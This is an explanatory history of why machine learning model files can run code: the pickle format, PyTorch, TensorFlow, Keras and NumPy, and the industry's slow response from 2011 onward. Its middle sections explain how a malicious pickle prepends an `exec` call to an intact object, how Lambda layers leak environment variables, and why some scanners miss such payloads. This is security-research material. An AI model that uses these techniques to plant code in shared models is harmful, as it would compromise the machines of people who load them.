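# Early warnings that machine learning model files can run code, and why they changed little before 2023

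## What a model file contains and how loading one can run code

People share machine learning models as files, and some common file formats let the sender run code on the recipient's computer when the recipient opens the file. The main example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which PyTorch, the leading library for building models, uses by default. From 2011 onwards, security researchers described the danger in talks, blog posts, tools and working demonstrations. For more than a decade afterwards, people who shared models largely continued to download strangers' files and load them with a line or two of code.

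Most models are shared through model hubs, websites where people upload and download them. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so engineers start from one that somebody else has trained. The largest hub belongs to the company Hugging Face and hosted over 1.8 million models, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to load such models safely. PyTorch Hub, by contrast, is an index of links to code repositories on GitHub. Some libraries download models from GitHub automatically, according to *Never a dill moment*, an article by the security firm Trail of Bits. A user of those libraries may never handle the model file.

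### Weights, structure and the file that holds them

A trained model consists of weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and a structure, which describes what arithmetic to do with those numbers and in what order. The small image classifier in PyTorch's tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) is a simple example of this division. Its weights are 62,006 numbers stored in ten arrays. Its structure is a Python class of fewer than twenty lines that filters the image, shrinks it, filters and shrinks it again, then passes the result through three more layers. The shrinking step has no learned numbers, so it has no array.

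The weights themselves are data and don't run code. The risk comes from the model file, or checkpoint, which often holds other Python objects as well. To resume an interrupted training run, a researcher needs the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of passes made through the data and the latest error figure. According to Inkawhich, such a checkpoint is two to three times the size of the model alone. Software has to write these different kinds of objects into one file and rebuild them later.

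### Why researchers used pickle

Serialization writes an object in memory to a file, and deserialization rebuilds the object from the file. Python's built-in module for both is pickle, so Python programmers call them pickling and unpickling. Pickle can handle nearly every type of Python object. JSON, a plain-text format common on the web, is an obvious alternative, but Kerr and Warsaw point out in *pickle*, the module's page in the Python manual, that by default JSON handles only some of Python's own data types and none of the classes that a programmer has defined.

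Even pickle's critics acknowledge that it is convenient. Batchelder, in *Pickle's nine flaws*, lists insecurity first but notes that pickle needs no schema, or advance description of the data. Trail of Bits also points out that pickle requires no extra installation and lets researchers stop training, save their progress, and resume later. The programmer Evan Sangaline, who examines the format instruction by instruction in *Dangerous Pickles* (2017), thought pickling "pretty great" because it worked on almost any object.

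Pickle is a reasonable choice for a researcher who plans to reopen a file the following week. Many PyTorch users never consciously chose it, since the library's saving function calls pickle for them. A file saved this way for private use can also be published unchanged, which shifts the risk to the people who load it.

### How unpickling works

A pickle is a list of instructions for building an object, whereas a JSON file describes one. Python carries out the instructions when it loads the file. In the comments of Python's source code, the developers call a pickle "a program" for a virtual machine, the pickle machine. Each instruction is an opcode. The machine has a stack, which is a pile of objects that opcodes add to and take from at the top, and a memo, which is a numbered store for objects it will need again. It executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The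 object then on top of the stack is the result.

Loading a pickled plain string only rebuilds the string. *Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation, shows a short sentence whose pickle has five opcodes. Two record the format version and the length, one pushes the sentence onto the stack, one copies it into the memo, and STOP returns it.

Loading an object of a programmer's own class takes more steps. Pickle stores only the name of a function or class and the name of the module (the Python code file or library) that contains it, not the code itself. The recipient's copy of Python uses these names to find the code. The opcode GLOBAL imports the named function or class and pushes it onto the stack. A second opcode, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result.

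Both opcodes have a legitimate use. A programmer can give a class a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments that will recreate the object, and pickle writes both into the file. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with an array of weights whose `__reduce__` method names a function that reads the numbers back from disk. But the standard unpickler accepts any function it can import, and an attacker can write the opcodes by hand without defining a class.

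In a first attempt at a malicious pickle, Sangaline wrote a class with a method that printed a message on unpickling. It worked where Python already had the class and failed with an error everywhere else, because the file contained the class's name but not its code. The attacker therefore needs a function that every victim already has. Python includes several, such as the built-in functions `eval` and `exec`, which run Python code they receive as text, and `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system.

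Hugging Face's worked example uses `exec`. It starts with an ordinary 43-byte pickle of the string "my friend needs to know this" and uses Fickling, a tool that Trail of Bits released in 2021, to insert 51 bytes of new instructions in front, leaving the original bytes unchanged. When it loads the file, the machine does the following:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
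|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the built-in function `exec` | `exec` |
| MARK | Puts down a marker | `exec`, marker |
| UNICODE | Pushes the text of a one-line program that prints a message | `exec`, marker, program text |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a set of arguments | `exec`, arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls `exec` with the arguments, and the message appears on the screen | `None` (the call's empty result) |
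| PROTO, FRAME | Read the version and length of the original pickle | `None` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the original string | `None`, the string |
| MEMOIZE | Copies the string into the memo | `None`, the string |
| STOP | Returns the string | `None` |

The recipient sees the message and then gets exactly the string that the sender pickled. The only irregularity is the `None` left on the stack. According to comments in Python's source, the stack should be empty after STOP, but the unpickler returns the string anyway. The example prints the message only to show that code ran. A payload, the attacker's code inside the file, could run without printing anything, and the recipient would get the expected object and have no reason to look further.

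Kerr and Warsaw include an even shorter example in the manual, a hand-written pickle that imports `os.system` and runs a command that prints "hello world". Loading it returns 0, the command's exit status, so someone expecting a model would notice the problem. An attacker can avoid this by adding the call in front of an intact pickle, so that loading still returns the expected object.

The pickle machine has no loops, conditional instructions or arithmetic. Trail of Bits add that it keeps its instructions apart from the memory it writes to, so a pickle cannot rewrite itself as it runs. These limits apply to the opcodes but not to the functions they call. Once REDUCE has called `exec`, the text runs in the ordinary Python interpreter and can do whatever the user's own programs can do, including reading files and sending them elsewhere. Python's developers also list "no function calls" among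 the machine's limits, but REDUCE does call functions, so they presumably meant that one stretch of a pickle cannot call another as a subroutine. GLOBAL is a risk even without REDUCE, because it imports a module, which runs the code in that module.

A programmer can restrict what GLOBAL may import. Kerr and Warsaw give a short example of an unpickler that permits five harmless names, such as `range` and `set`, and raises an error for `os.system` or `eval`. Trail of Bits found no such restriction in any of the machine learning libraries they inspected. They also doubted that one would have helped much, because they thought an attacker could almost always get around it.

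### What torch.load does with the file

PyTorch users write model files with `torch.save` and read them with `torch.load`. Since version 1.6, the file has been a ZIP archive, and PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes its contents. A folder named `data` contains the raw arrays of numbers, which make up nearly all of a large model's file. A separate entry, `data.pkl`, is a pickle of everything else, including how the arrays fit together. `torch.load` unpickles `data.pkl`, so an attacker can alter only that entry and leave every weight untouched.

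PyTorch users usually save a model in one of two ways. The first is to pass the whole model object to `torch.save`. The resulting pickle records where to find the model's class but does not contain the class's code, so loading can fail if the recipient does not have the class or has since moved it. The second is to save only the `state_dict`, a dictionary that maps each layer's name to its array of weights. The recipient then builds a model from the class's source code and copies the saved weights into it.

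PyTorch's developers recommend saving the dictionary of weights for compatibility. An earlier edition of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* contains the same advice, with the explanation that a model saved whole "can break in various ways" when the surrounding code changes. Following this advice doesn't make a file safe, because `torch.save` pickles the dictionary too, and a file with "only the weights" in it can contain more than numbers. Even a harmless dictionary of weights needs some function calls to rebuild its arrays, so the presence of such calls proves nothing about the sender's intentions.

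The sender also decides what the file contains, whatever the recipient believes. PyTorch's function for copying weights into a model, `load_state_dict`, checks by default that the names in the dictionary match the model's layers. But it accepts only a dictionary already in memory, and Inkawhich reminds readers in the tutorial that they must deserialize the file first. Any payload in the file therefore runs before PyTorch checks the names.

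This describes the default behavior of `torch.load` before version 2.6. PyTorch's developers called that default "inherently unsafe" in PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, their announcement of its replacement. The function now defaults to weights-only loading, a restricted mode that blocks functions and classes outside a permitted list. The current manual page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

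### The warning in Python's manual

This risk was publicly documented. Near the top of their page, Kerr and Warsaw warn that the pickle module "is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." They explain that malicious data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling", and they advise against unpickling any data that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with. Arbitrary code execution means that an attacker can run any program they choose on someone else's machine, and it is one of the most serious kinds of software flaw.

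The warning is much older than the sharing of model files. In the Python 2.2 manual, section *3.14.6 Security* advised against unpickling any string of dubious origin. A footnote said that a module in Python's own library tried by default to unpickle the cookies it received from web browsers, and called this "a huge security hole". As a partial safeguard, Python 2.2's unpickler refused to call a function unless a programmer had marked it as safe.

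Python's developers removed the safeguard in version 2.3. In *PEP 307*, the proposal that made the change, van Rossum and Peters (2003) argued that the check gave "a false sense of security". Nobody had audited the code thoroughly enough to show that it worked, and known bugs made it easy to bypass. They thought people were better off knowing that a protocol was insecure than trusting one that nobody had properly checked. Comments in Python's source code add a second reason, that no use of pickle justified the effort of such an audit. The decision was defensible in 2003, but it left users relying on a written warning, which helps only those who read it and see that it applies to them.

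For years, Python's warning about pickle was also vague about the consequences. The Python 3.1 manual described pickle as "not intended to be secure against erroneous or maliciously constructed data" (Python), which could as easily suggest a crash or a corrupted object as a stranger's program running on the reader's machine. Sangaline, who quoted a close variant in 2017, had read the warning "countless times" and had wondered only in passing what such data would look like. By version 3.9, the manual stated that a pickle could execute code. By version 1.8.1, PyTorch's manual entry for `torch.load` also carried a warning, which described pickle as "known to be insecure" (PyTorch).

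Vague wording may explain some of the early inattention, but it cannot explain why pickle was still common in March 2025. Kellas and colleagues examined the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month at that time and found that 44.9% contained a pickle model. That figure overstates how many people had no alternative, because some of those repositories also held a copy in safetensors, a weights-only format that Hugging Face had released in 2022. But repositories that offered only pickle were still downloaded more than 400 million times a month. The manuals for both the language and the library documented the danger, which leaves the question of why the people who published and loaded models changed their practice so little.

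## Black Hat 2011: a guide to exploiting pickle before it carried models

Model users may have changed so little partly because the early warnings were addressed to other people. In August 2011 Marco Slaviero, of the security company SensePost, gave a talk called "Sour Pickles" at Black Hat USA, a major security conference. It was a guide to attacking pickle, and its targets were web applications, network services and carelessly stored files. The accompanying white paper doesn't discuss machine learning. Python's developers had known of the danger for years and in 2003 had decided to stop trying to fix it.

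### Python gives up on safe unpickling

In the manual for Python 1.5.2, the developers noted that pickle did not store code objects, which at least avoided "the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program". Epler (2002), in *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module*, quoted that line to a Python mailing list and added a short script that got round this protection. The script made a pickle that named an ordinary function where Python expected a class, and loading the pickle created a file on the reader's disk.

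According to Epler, programmers had always assumed that something like this was possible, and Python's developers had closed the holes one at a time. Version 2.0 stopped passing pickled strings to `eval`, and version 2.2 refused to call anything a programmer had not marked as safe. Many Linux distributions still shipped version 1.5.2, which had both holes. But Epler knew of no program in which the flaw led directly to a break-in.

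Six months later Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, wanted to remove the version 2.2 check. In *new features for 2.3?*, van Rossum (2003) wrote that unpickling data from an untrusted source was "insane" and that "nothing can help us there". Another programmer asked about Webware, a web toolkit that unpickled messages through a filter admitting only trusted classes. Van Rossum agreed to keep the feature that made such filters possible but would not vouch for their safety. He had not written pickle with safety in mind, and he thought it might have "conceptual holes" that nobody could close without redesigning it.

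The change followed within the month. In a source-code comment of 29 January, Python's developers (2003) announced "the abandonment of any pretense" that unpickling a stranger's data might be safe. Two days later van Rossum and Peters opened PEP 307, which set out the reasoning about a false sense of security. Most of it is about making pickles smaller, and the security change takes up three paragraphs and a warning. The warning was not to unpickle data from "an untrusted or unauthenticated source", and it applied to earlier versions of Python too, whatever checks they contained. Over the next fourteen years, writer after writer quoted some version of that warning and then described programmers who had not followed it.

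### From open web caches to a conference talk

SensePost's researchers began looking at pickle in 2010 while examining memcached servers that strangers could reach over the internet. Websites use memcached to keep frequently requested data in memory. *Playing with Python Pickle #1* (2010) reports that, apart from fragments of web pages, pickled Python objects were the most common kind of data on these servers. The post calls it "particularly intriguing" that pickle's developers had deliberately removed its protections. They had relied on programmers to keep untrusted data away from the unpickler. But anyone who could reach a website's cache could overwrite its contents, so even a website that unpickled only its own cached data could be loading untrusted data.

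Nelson Elhage found a more direct version of the mistake in March 2011. A server unpickled a login token from anyone who connected before checking the signature meant to prove the token genuine, so an attacker's code would run before the check. In *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011), on the blog Made of Bugs, Elhage used a simplified copy of the server to show how an attacker could get a command line on it. "Nothing in here is novel", Elhage wrote, but few of the friends Elhage had asked knew how easy the attack was.

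Slaviero spoke at Black Hat five months later. The talk's abstract, Black Hat's *Sour Pickles* (2011), described published exploits as "toy examples only", while the white paper has the milder "simple examples only". Slaviero (2011) had found a handful of demonstrations in Python's documentation and on blogs, and all but Elhage's ran a single operating-system command. None was "reliable, weaponised or immediately useful" against a real program. "Toy" is a little unfair to Elhage, who had worked from real code. But Elhage had to guess how many other people were connected to the server, and Slaviero wanted attacks that worked every time.

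The talk was for people who had already found a flaw and wanted to know what they could do with it. These were penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, and the web developers who have to fix what the testers find. Slaviero prepared some attacks for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python, and for App Engine, Google's service for hosting web applications.

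### The two tools

The pickle machine's instructions can call a function but can't directly use the methods of an object that the function returns. For example, a pickle can open a file but has no direct way to read from it. Slaviero's main technical advance was to reach those methods through Python's built-in functions for inspecting objects. He could then translate any simple Python script without loops or branches into a pickle.

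One of the two tools he released, Converttopickle, automated this translation. The other, Anapickle, inserted a ready-made payload into an existing pickle, matching the type of the value it replaced so that the program loading the file would keep running normally. Slaviero also described placing the payload in front of an intact pickle, as in Hugging Face's later example, and advised attackers to leave the stack empty afterwards.

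Anapickle also contained a simulator that was useful to defenders. It stepped through a pickle's instructions and listed the functions the pickle would call. Slaviero included it so that the tool would not have to load unknown pickles, which would have exposed its user to the flaw he was studying. Pickle scanners likewise read a file's instructions without running them. But the simulator was part of an attack tool, and it handled only the oldest, text-based version of the format.

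### A survey without a count

Slaviero also tried to find out how common the problem was. He used two code search engines, Google Code Search and Nullege, and looked through the hundred most downloaded Python applications on SourceForge, a site for sharing open-source software. He searched for obvious mistakes, such as unpickling part of a web request, and for public bug reports that contained pickle's characteristic error messages. He did not analyze any program's source code in full.

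The result was "a number of vulnerable applications". The white paper has no total for either the programs examined or the flaws found, so the survey shows that vulnerable programs existed but cannot support an estimate of how many. Its examples are more informative:

- Peach, a tool that tests software by feeding it malformed data, sent pickles over the network and unpickled them before checking the password. Its author already knew.
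- The US Public Broadcasting Service had left a memcached server open in 2010, with pickled web content inside that anyone could change.
- PyTables, a library for managing large datasets, would in some circumstances unpickle the title that a user gave to a new table. Its documentation did not mention the risk.

SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011) reports that Slaviero demonstrated bugs on stage in the PyTables library, security software, typical web applications and peer-to-peer software. He also showed a flaw in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. None of these programs was a machine learning tool, although scientists used PyTables for simulations and in the earth sciences.

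### The attacker Slaviero had in mind

In Slaviero's diagram of an attack, the victim pickles an object, the attacker alters the pickle, and the victim loads it. The attacker might intercept the pickle on an unprotected wireless network, or change it in a database, a cache or a file with loose permissions. Slaviero had seen real programs load pickles from a directory for temporary files, a pattern he called "very often vulnerable". In all these cases, the original pickle is harmless and was made by the program's owner.

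Slaviero also considered flaws that let one party to an exchange attack the other, which he thought were the most common kind. He pointed out that the attacker could be the server, although programmers usually expect it to be the client, the user who sends data to the server. A person might trust a server for a roughly accurate weather report, he wrote, without wanting it to run code on their machine. Someone who downloads a model is in the same position, because they trust the uploader to have trained it well but have not agreed to run the uploader's programs.

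His first rule was that nobody should pass pickles between parties who do not trust each other equally. He advised parties who do trust each other to encrypt the connection, or to sign each pickle and verify the signature before loading it. Elhage's server had loaded the pickle first. He also advised programmers to restrict who can write to stored pickles and to ask whether they need the format at all.

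Slaviero rejected the idea of filtering a pickle for dangerous contents. Some programmers had written "safe" unpicklers that accepted only names on an approved list, and he escaped from one that allowed just four of Python's built-in functions. He concluded that a programmer should never try to clean a pickle: "Either trust completely or discard."

That conclusion goes further than the demonstration. Escaping from one list of four functions shows that such lists are easy to get wrong, not that every list must fail, and PyTorch eventually adopted a permitted list as its default. The advice was practical for a web developer, who could usually switch to JSON or sign the data, but not for a researcher who wanted a stranger's trained model. A signature would show who had made the file and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether the stranger was trustworthy, and discarding the file meant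 doing without the model.

### General warnings after 2011

Most of those who cited Slaviero were other security specialists. irq5's *32C3 CTF Write-up* (2015), a solution to a puzzle from a hacking contest, lists the white paper as further reading. In 2022, the talk *Backdooring Pickles* echoed the white paper's title. Schulz and Bonner (2024), in *We R in a right pickle with all these insecure serialization formats*, credited Slaviero's Black Hat work and complained of "a major lack of awareness" since then.

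Working programmers heard the same warning from other programmers. In Lincoln Loop's *Playing with Pickle Security*, a web developer reported that a search of the code-sharing site GitHub for the function that unpickles a string returned 36,375 results. Most of those uses may have been harmless, but the developer took about ten minutes to find a project that companies used and break into it.

The post's explanation is that few programmers reread the manual each time they use a module, and some depend on other people's code that unpickles data without their knowledge. The developer wanted Python to put the warning where programmers would see it, either as a message on every call or in a function name such as `load_trusted_string`. Such a name would have made programmers state in their code that the data was trustworthy.

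Sangaline's search for the warning's meaning led him to PEP 307. He ended his 2017 article by offering his company's help with web scraping and machine learning, but he did not mention that people also saved trained models as pickles. readloud's *Python Pickle RCE* (2023), a page of attack notes, links to David Hamann's 5 April 2020 post on exploiting pickle.

### Models were already in pickles

Slaviero did not mention machine learning models, though people were already storing smaller ones in pickles when he spoke. PyTorch did not yet exist, and it was 2021 before Trail of Bits described many machine learning models as pickle files "under the hood".

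The Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK) is a Python library for analyzing text. In the March 2010 thread *What is the simple nltk.pos_tag() method's accuracy?*, Raymond (2010) asked NLTK's mailing list how accurate the library's standard tagger was, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. He said he had chosen it partly out of "trust for nltk's developers". Another member told him that `pos_tag()` loaded a trained tagger from a pickle file. A third suggested that he train his own tagger and pickle it to save time, since the library's default taggers worked that way, but did not mention security.

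*Getting started*, the early 2011 tutorial for version 0.7.1 of the library now called scikit-learn, taught the same habit. The reader trains a classifier, pickles it and loads it back, and the tutorial gives no warning.

Strangers were not swapping models in either case. The scikit-learn tutorial has readers reload a model they have just trained. NLTK's users already ran its developers' code, so a pickle from the same developers added little risk as long as nobody tampered with it in transit. Slaviero's reasoning about malicious servers applied in principle to the later practice of strangers sharing models, but he was not warning people about models, and it would be wrong to count his talk as advice that the machine learning community heard and ignored.

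A better candidate for an early warning came about three years later, from inside the field. Garreta's *added a new section on model persistence* gave scikit-learn's manual a page warning that pickle "could call any arbitrary function" on loading. The page reprinted Python's warning and referred readers to *Pickles are for Delis, not Software*, Gaynor's talk at the 2014 PyCon conference for Python programmers. Garreta also pointed to the page from the beginners' tutorial, so anyone who learned to save a model from these pages now had the warning in front of them. But the page still taught pickle as the way to save a model, and it gave as much space to the more ordinary problem that a saved model might not load in a later version of the library.

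In *Advanced Pickle Security*, a talk at PyOhio 2018, lvh said that pickle was especially popular in scientific Python and that many users had good reasons for choosing it, so "just telling them not to isn't very helpful".

NLTK was still distributing model files that carried the risk in June 2024, when its pickled downloads received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-39705* (2024), an untrusted package fetched through NLTK's download feature could run code on the user's machine, and the affected packages included one of its taggers. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but Ubuntu's maintainers left several releases of their Linux system unpatched because they judged the changes "too intrusive".

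## TensorFlow 2017 to 2018: a library declares that models are programs

The warnings about pickle concerned one file format, but the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, wrote that every TensorFlow model is a program. The statement appears in the library's security policy, a file called SECURITY.md that accompanies the source code. The policy probably dates from early 2018, shortly after a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent began reporting flaws in the library. Google fixed those flaws, which were ordinary programming errors, but it intended models to remain programs.

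### Tencent's reports

In December 2017 Tencent's Blade Team announced that it had found a "significant security loophole" in TensorFlow while reviewing the library's code. The team's head, Yang Yong, told TechNode (2017) that a hacker could probably take control of a robot built with the vulnerable component. According to *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform* (Dou, 2017), the team sent Google the details and asked it to rewrite the code.

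Neither article mentions model files, so readers learned that programmers who built on TensorFlow were at risk, but not that the danger could come from a file. An unnamed person at Google's Beijing office came closest in Caixin Global's *Tencent Finds Vulnerabilities in Google’s AI System* (2017), saying that users of an open-source platform could be vulnerable to third-party software they had not tested.

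A month before Tencent, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) had disclosed flaws in the TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch libraries in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*. They pointed out that a model needs little code of its own, but the library underneath is large and depends on many other packages. An attacker could use bugs in the library or those packages to crash an application, make it fail to recognize something, or take over the system.

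TensorFlow's developers credited Blade Team with one unnumbered flaw and with all six of their numbered advisories for 2018:

| Advisory | Flaw | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Unnumbered | Read outside the permitted area of memory | Up to 1.4 |
| TFSA-2018-001 | The same kind of error in reading BMP images | Up to 1.6 |
| TFSA-2018-002 | Null pointer error in reading GIF images | Up to 1.5 |
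| TFSA-2018-003 | Flaw in how a TensorFlow Lite tool parsed FlatBuffer files | Up to 1.7 |
| TFSA-2018-004 | Read outside the permitted area of memory, caused by a checkpoint's meta file | Up to 1.7 |
| TFSA-2018-005 | Memory-copying error in an old version of Snappy, a compression library | Up to 1.7 |
| TFSA-2018-006 | Invalid memory access caused by a crafted configuration file | Up to 1.7 |

The fourth advisory is the most relevant to people who share models, because a checkpoint's meta file is shared along with the saved weights. Tenable's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019) describes the flaw as a buffer overflow with "context-dependent" exploitation and rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. That rating is based on the attack needing no action from the victim, although somebody has to load the file.

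The other published descriptions are of real bugs with much milder effects than a hijacked robot. A crafted configuration file could crash TensorFlow or expose part of its memory, according to *Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer* (2019), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source flaws. The BMP flaw could also expose memory, according to OSV's *CVE-2018-21233* (2020). The CVE entries also came late, in April 2019 for the checkpoint and configuration flaws and in May 2020 for the BMP flaw.

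### The policy and its date

An early edition of TensorFlow's policy includes an encryption key for confidential reports. The key is timestamped 26 January 2018, about six weeks after Tencent's announcement, so this edition cannot be earlier. A software package dated 26 November 2019 contains a copy of the policy with the same opening statement, so the statement was public by then. The policy most likely dates from early 2018, because a team would normally create such a key when it first invited reports. The timing suggests that Tencent's findings prompted the policy, but that is only an inference.

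TensorFlow's developers wrote that "TensorFlow models are programs, and need to be treated as such." A TensorFlow model is a computation graph, a set of operations linked so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Most operations do arithmetic, but the developers warned that a running graph may also read and write files, use the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the person running it.

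Their general rule was to run untrusted models only inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. They suggested nsjail, a separate Google tool. They thought it possible in theory to limit a model to a short list of safe operations, but still recommended the sandbox.

The developers also warned about weights that arrive without a graph. Suppose a website lets users upload weights for a fixed model to compare how well they perform. If the model's graph has a harmless branch and an unsafe one, and a number in the weights decides which one runs, a user can trigger the unsafe branch by uploading only data.

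### How a graph differs from a pickle

Unlike a pickle, which can name any Python function on the recipient's machine, a saved graph can use only the operations that TensorFlow provides. TensorFlow's standard format, SavedModel, stores the graph in Protocol Buffers, a Google data format. The security company HiddenLayer examined SavedModel in *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023) and concluded that an attacker could not run arbitrary Python directly from a saved graph. The company then tested what the permitted operations could do.

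One test model read a text file from the user's disk and returned the contents as its prediction. This helps only an attacker who can see the raw output, and many services return just a category such as "cat". HiddenLayer therefore built an image model that leaked a file byte by byte in response to particular pictures. Another model wrote a file to the disk. An attacker could use such a model to run code by overwriting a script that the machine will run later, provided that TensorFlow has permission to write there.

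In these tests the harmful operations ran when somebody used the model, whereas a malicious pickle runs its code as soon as somebody loads it. A careful recipient can therefore inspect a graph before running it, but inspection is difficult. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, identified 1,083 TensorFlow functions that persist in a saved model and used 20 of them to build attacks that leaked files, exposed the user's IP address, ran arbitrary code and gave access to a command line. Hugging Face, Google's TensorFlow Hub and the scanning program ModelScan detected none of these attacks. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, attribute such failures to scanners that look for listed suspicious functions without analysing what a function can do.

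### Python code inside Keras models

Keras is a simpler interface to TensorFlow, in which a programmer builds a model by stacking layers. Most layers are standard operations, but a Lambda layer can hold any Python function. When the programmer saves the model, Keras converts that function to bytecode, the compiled form of Python, and stores it in the file. HiddenLayer found that just loading such a model from the older HDF5 format ran the function, so Lambda layers pose the same danger as pickle even though they don't use it.

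*Abusing ML model file formats to create malware on AI systems*, an article on the wiki of Microsoft's security tool Counterfit, shows how hard this can be to notice. In its demonstration, a Lambda layer sends the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords, to a remote server, then passes its input on unchanged so that the model's predictions stay the same. The article reports that nobody on the project had yet seen such an attack in the wild.

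*TensorFlow Remote Code Execution with Malicious Model*, a blog post from September 2022, describes a cruder attempt on VGG16, an image classifier. The code ran, but the altered model no longer behaved like the original. The blogger also wrote a short detector that finds Lambda layers without loading the model, which is possible because an HDF5 file stores the model's structure as readable text.

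Keras's developers eventually added a check in version 2.13. It raises an error when a user loads a model that has a Lambda layer and is saved in Keras's newest file format, unless the user has turned off a setting called safe mode. The check did not cover models saved in the older formats.

### scikit-learn's caveat

scikit-learn's warning about pickled models was more than three years older than TensorFlow's policy. Garreta's draft, from around the middle of 2014, explained why pickle was unsafe. A later edition of scikit-learn's *Model persistence* has only the instruction "Never unpickle untrusted data". Someone who did not know what unpickling could do would have had to follow a link to Gaynor's conference talk to find out. By version 0.18, scikit-learn's developers had put a reason back, adding that loading such data could run malicious code.

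In May 2020 this caveat became grounds for disputing a new CVE, which described how scikit-learn could run commands from an untrusted file passed to `joblib.load`, the function its manual recommended for loading large models. OSV's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) gives the severity as 9.8. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2020-13092*, third parties dispute the entry because the function is "documented as unsafe" and using it securely is the user's responsibility. Nobody disputed that the file could run commands, but because of the documentation, this could be seen as the user's mistake rather than a flaw in the library.

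### Whether a harmful model is a bug

TensorFlow's developers used their policy in the same way. In the early edition they wrote, for example, that it is not a vulnerability if an operation designed to write files writes one, but it is a vulnerability if a matrix multiplication lets an attacker run code.

TensorFlow's developers have since narrowed their definition of a vulnerability. In the current edition, they accept a flaw only if it arises in a use they describe as safe, which excludes loading an untrusted model or checkpoint. The checkpoint flaw that Tencent reported would probably not qualify now, but the BMP and GIF flaws still would, because the developers list both image formats as safe.

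There are good reasons for this position. Google could not remove file access from TensorFlow without breaking legitimate models, and nobody blames Python when a malicious script deletes someone's files. The developers also had many vulnerability reports to handle. TensorFlow's advisories for 2023 reached at least number 20. *AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) generated models that triggered 66 known TensorFlow vulnerabilities and found six new ones. A bug that lets a stranger's model crash the program adds little risk if that model can already write to the disk.

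But the policy, like Python's warning about pickle, only helps people who read it. Feng and colleagues, most of them security researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, compared model collections to app stores but still listed malicious models as an "open question" in November 2021. TensorFlow's developers had answered that question at least two years earlier. Some of the people known to have read the policy were looking for attacks. HiddenLayer's researchers wrote that the passage on reading and writing files "immediately got our attention", and the blogger who altered VGG16 cited the policy to explain that the post did not report a vulnerability.

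CERT/CC, a US organization that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, focused on this problem in its note on Lambda layers, VU#253266. In the version of 18 April 2024, CERT/CC distinguished between an explicit and an implicit security policy. The explicit policy is what developers have written down, in this case that models are programs. The implicit policy is what users assume, which may be that a model loaded with a trusted library runs only that library's code and does nothing except compute predictions. CERT/CC urged developers to make both the written policy and the software match those assumptions.

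CERT/CC wrote only that it was "not clear" that everyone in the fast-growing community understood the risk, and it had no survey of users to support this. But the argument for a safe default doesn't depend on how many people misunderstood. The default protects users who have never opened SECURITY.md, and those who need Lambda layers can still turn it off.

Google told CERT/CC that the issue was not a vulnerability because its documentation covered it sufficiently. PyTorch's maintainers had given much the same answer to a similar report in 2021. CERT/CC assigned a CVE anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade to version 2.13 or later. Keras's developers had already built the protection, so the dispute was about whether to alert users of older versions. In February 2024 the developers had also added a section on secure use to Keras's *Security Policy*.

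Google gave HiddenLayer a similar answer twice. In 2023 HiddenLayer reported the file-reading and file-writing operations, and Google replied that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug and that users should sandbox untrusted models. HiddenLayer objected that not all users would do this, and that a malicious model could still steal or corrupt anything inside the sandbox, such as training data.

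The second report, on 25 June 2024, concerned TensorFlow Probability, an add-on for statistical models. HiddenLayer's *Tensorflow Probability Security Advisory Report* (2024) describes a layer whose function the library stored as a pickle inside an HDF5 model file. Loading the file unpickled the function, so an attacker could run code by substituting a malicious pickle. The victim had to tell Keras to accept that type of layer, which limited the attack to people who used the add-on. Google replied three days later that the risk did not meet its threshold for escalation and that HiddenLayer was free to publish.

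That reply was consistent with TensorFlow's policy, which already treated the whole file as untrusted code. But someone who had chosen TensorFlow partly to avoid pickle could still load a pickle without knowing it, and could not have learned where to look from the general statement that models are programs.

By January 2025, Google was also advising people who make models to consider a safe file format before they start building, or to convert a finished model to such a format before sharing it (*The New Frontier of Security*, 2025).

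## NumPy 2019: a disputed vulnerability report changes a default

NumPy's maintainers also responded to a vulnerability report by pointing to their documentation, but they later changed the software anyway. NumPy is a Python library that scientists use for arrays of numbers, and many machine learning libraries rely on it. Its `load` function could run code hidden in a file because it unpickled any Python objects it found there. This behavior was listed as CVE-2019-6446 on 16 January 2019. On 21 April, NumPy's developers released a version that refused to load pickled objects unless the user allowed it.

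### A switch that already existed

NumPy saves a single array in a .npy file and several arrays in a .npz file. It writes plain numbers as raw data, so most arrays need no pickle. Arrays can also hold other Python objects, and Virtanen (2015), in *numpy pickling problem*, pointed out that .npy files contain pickles only when they store these "object arrays". The `load` function also tried to unpickle any file it didn't recognize as an array.

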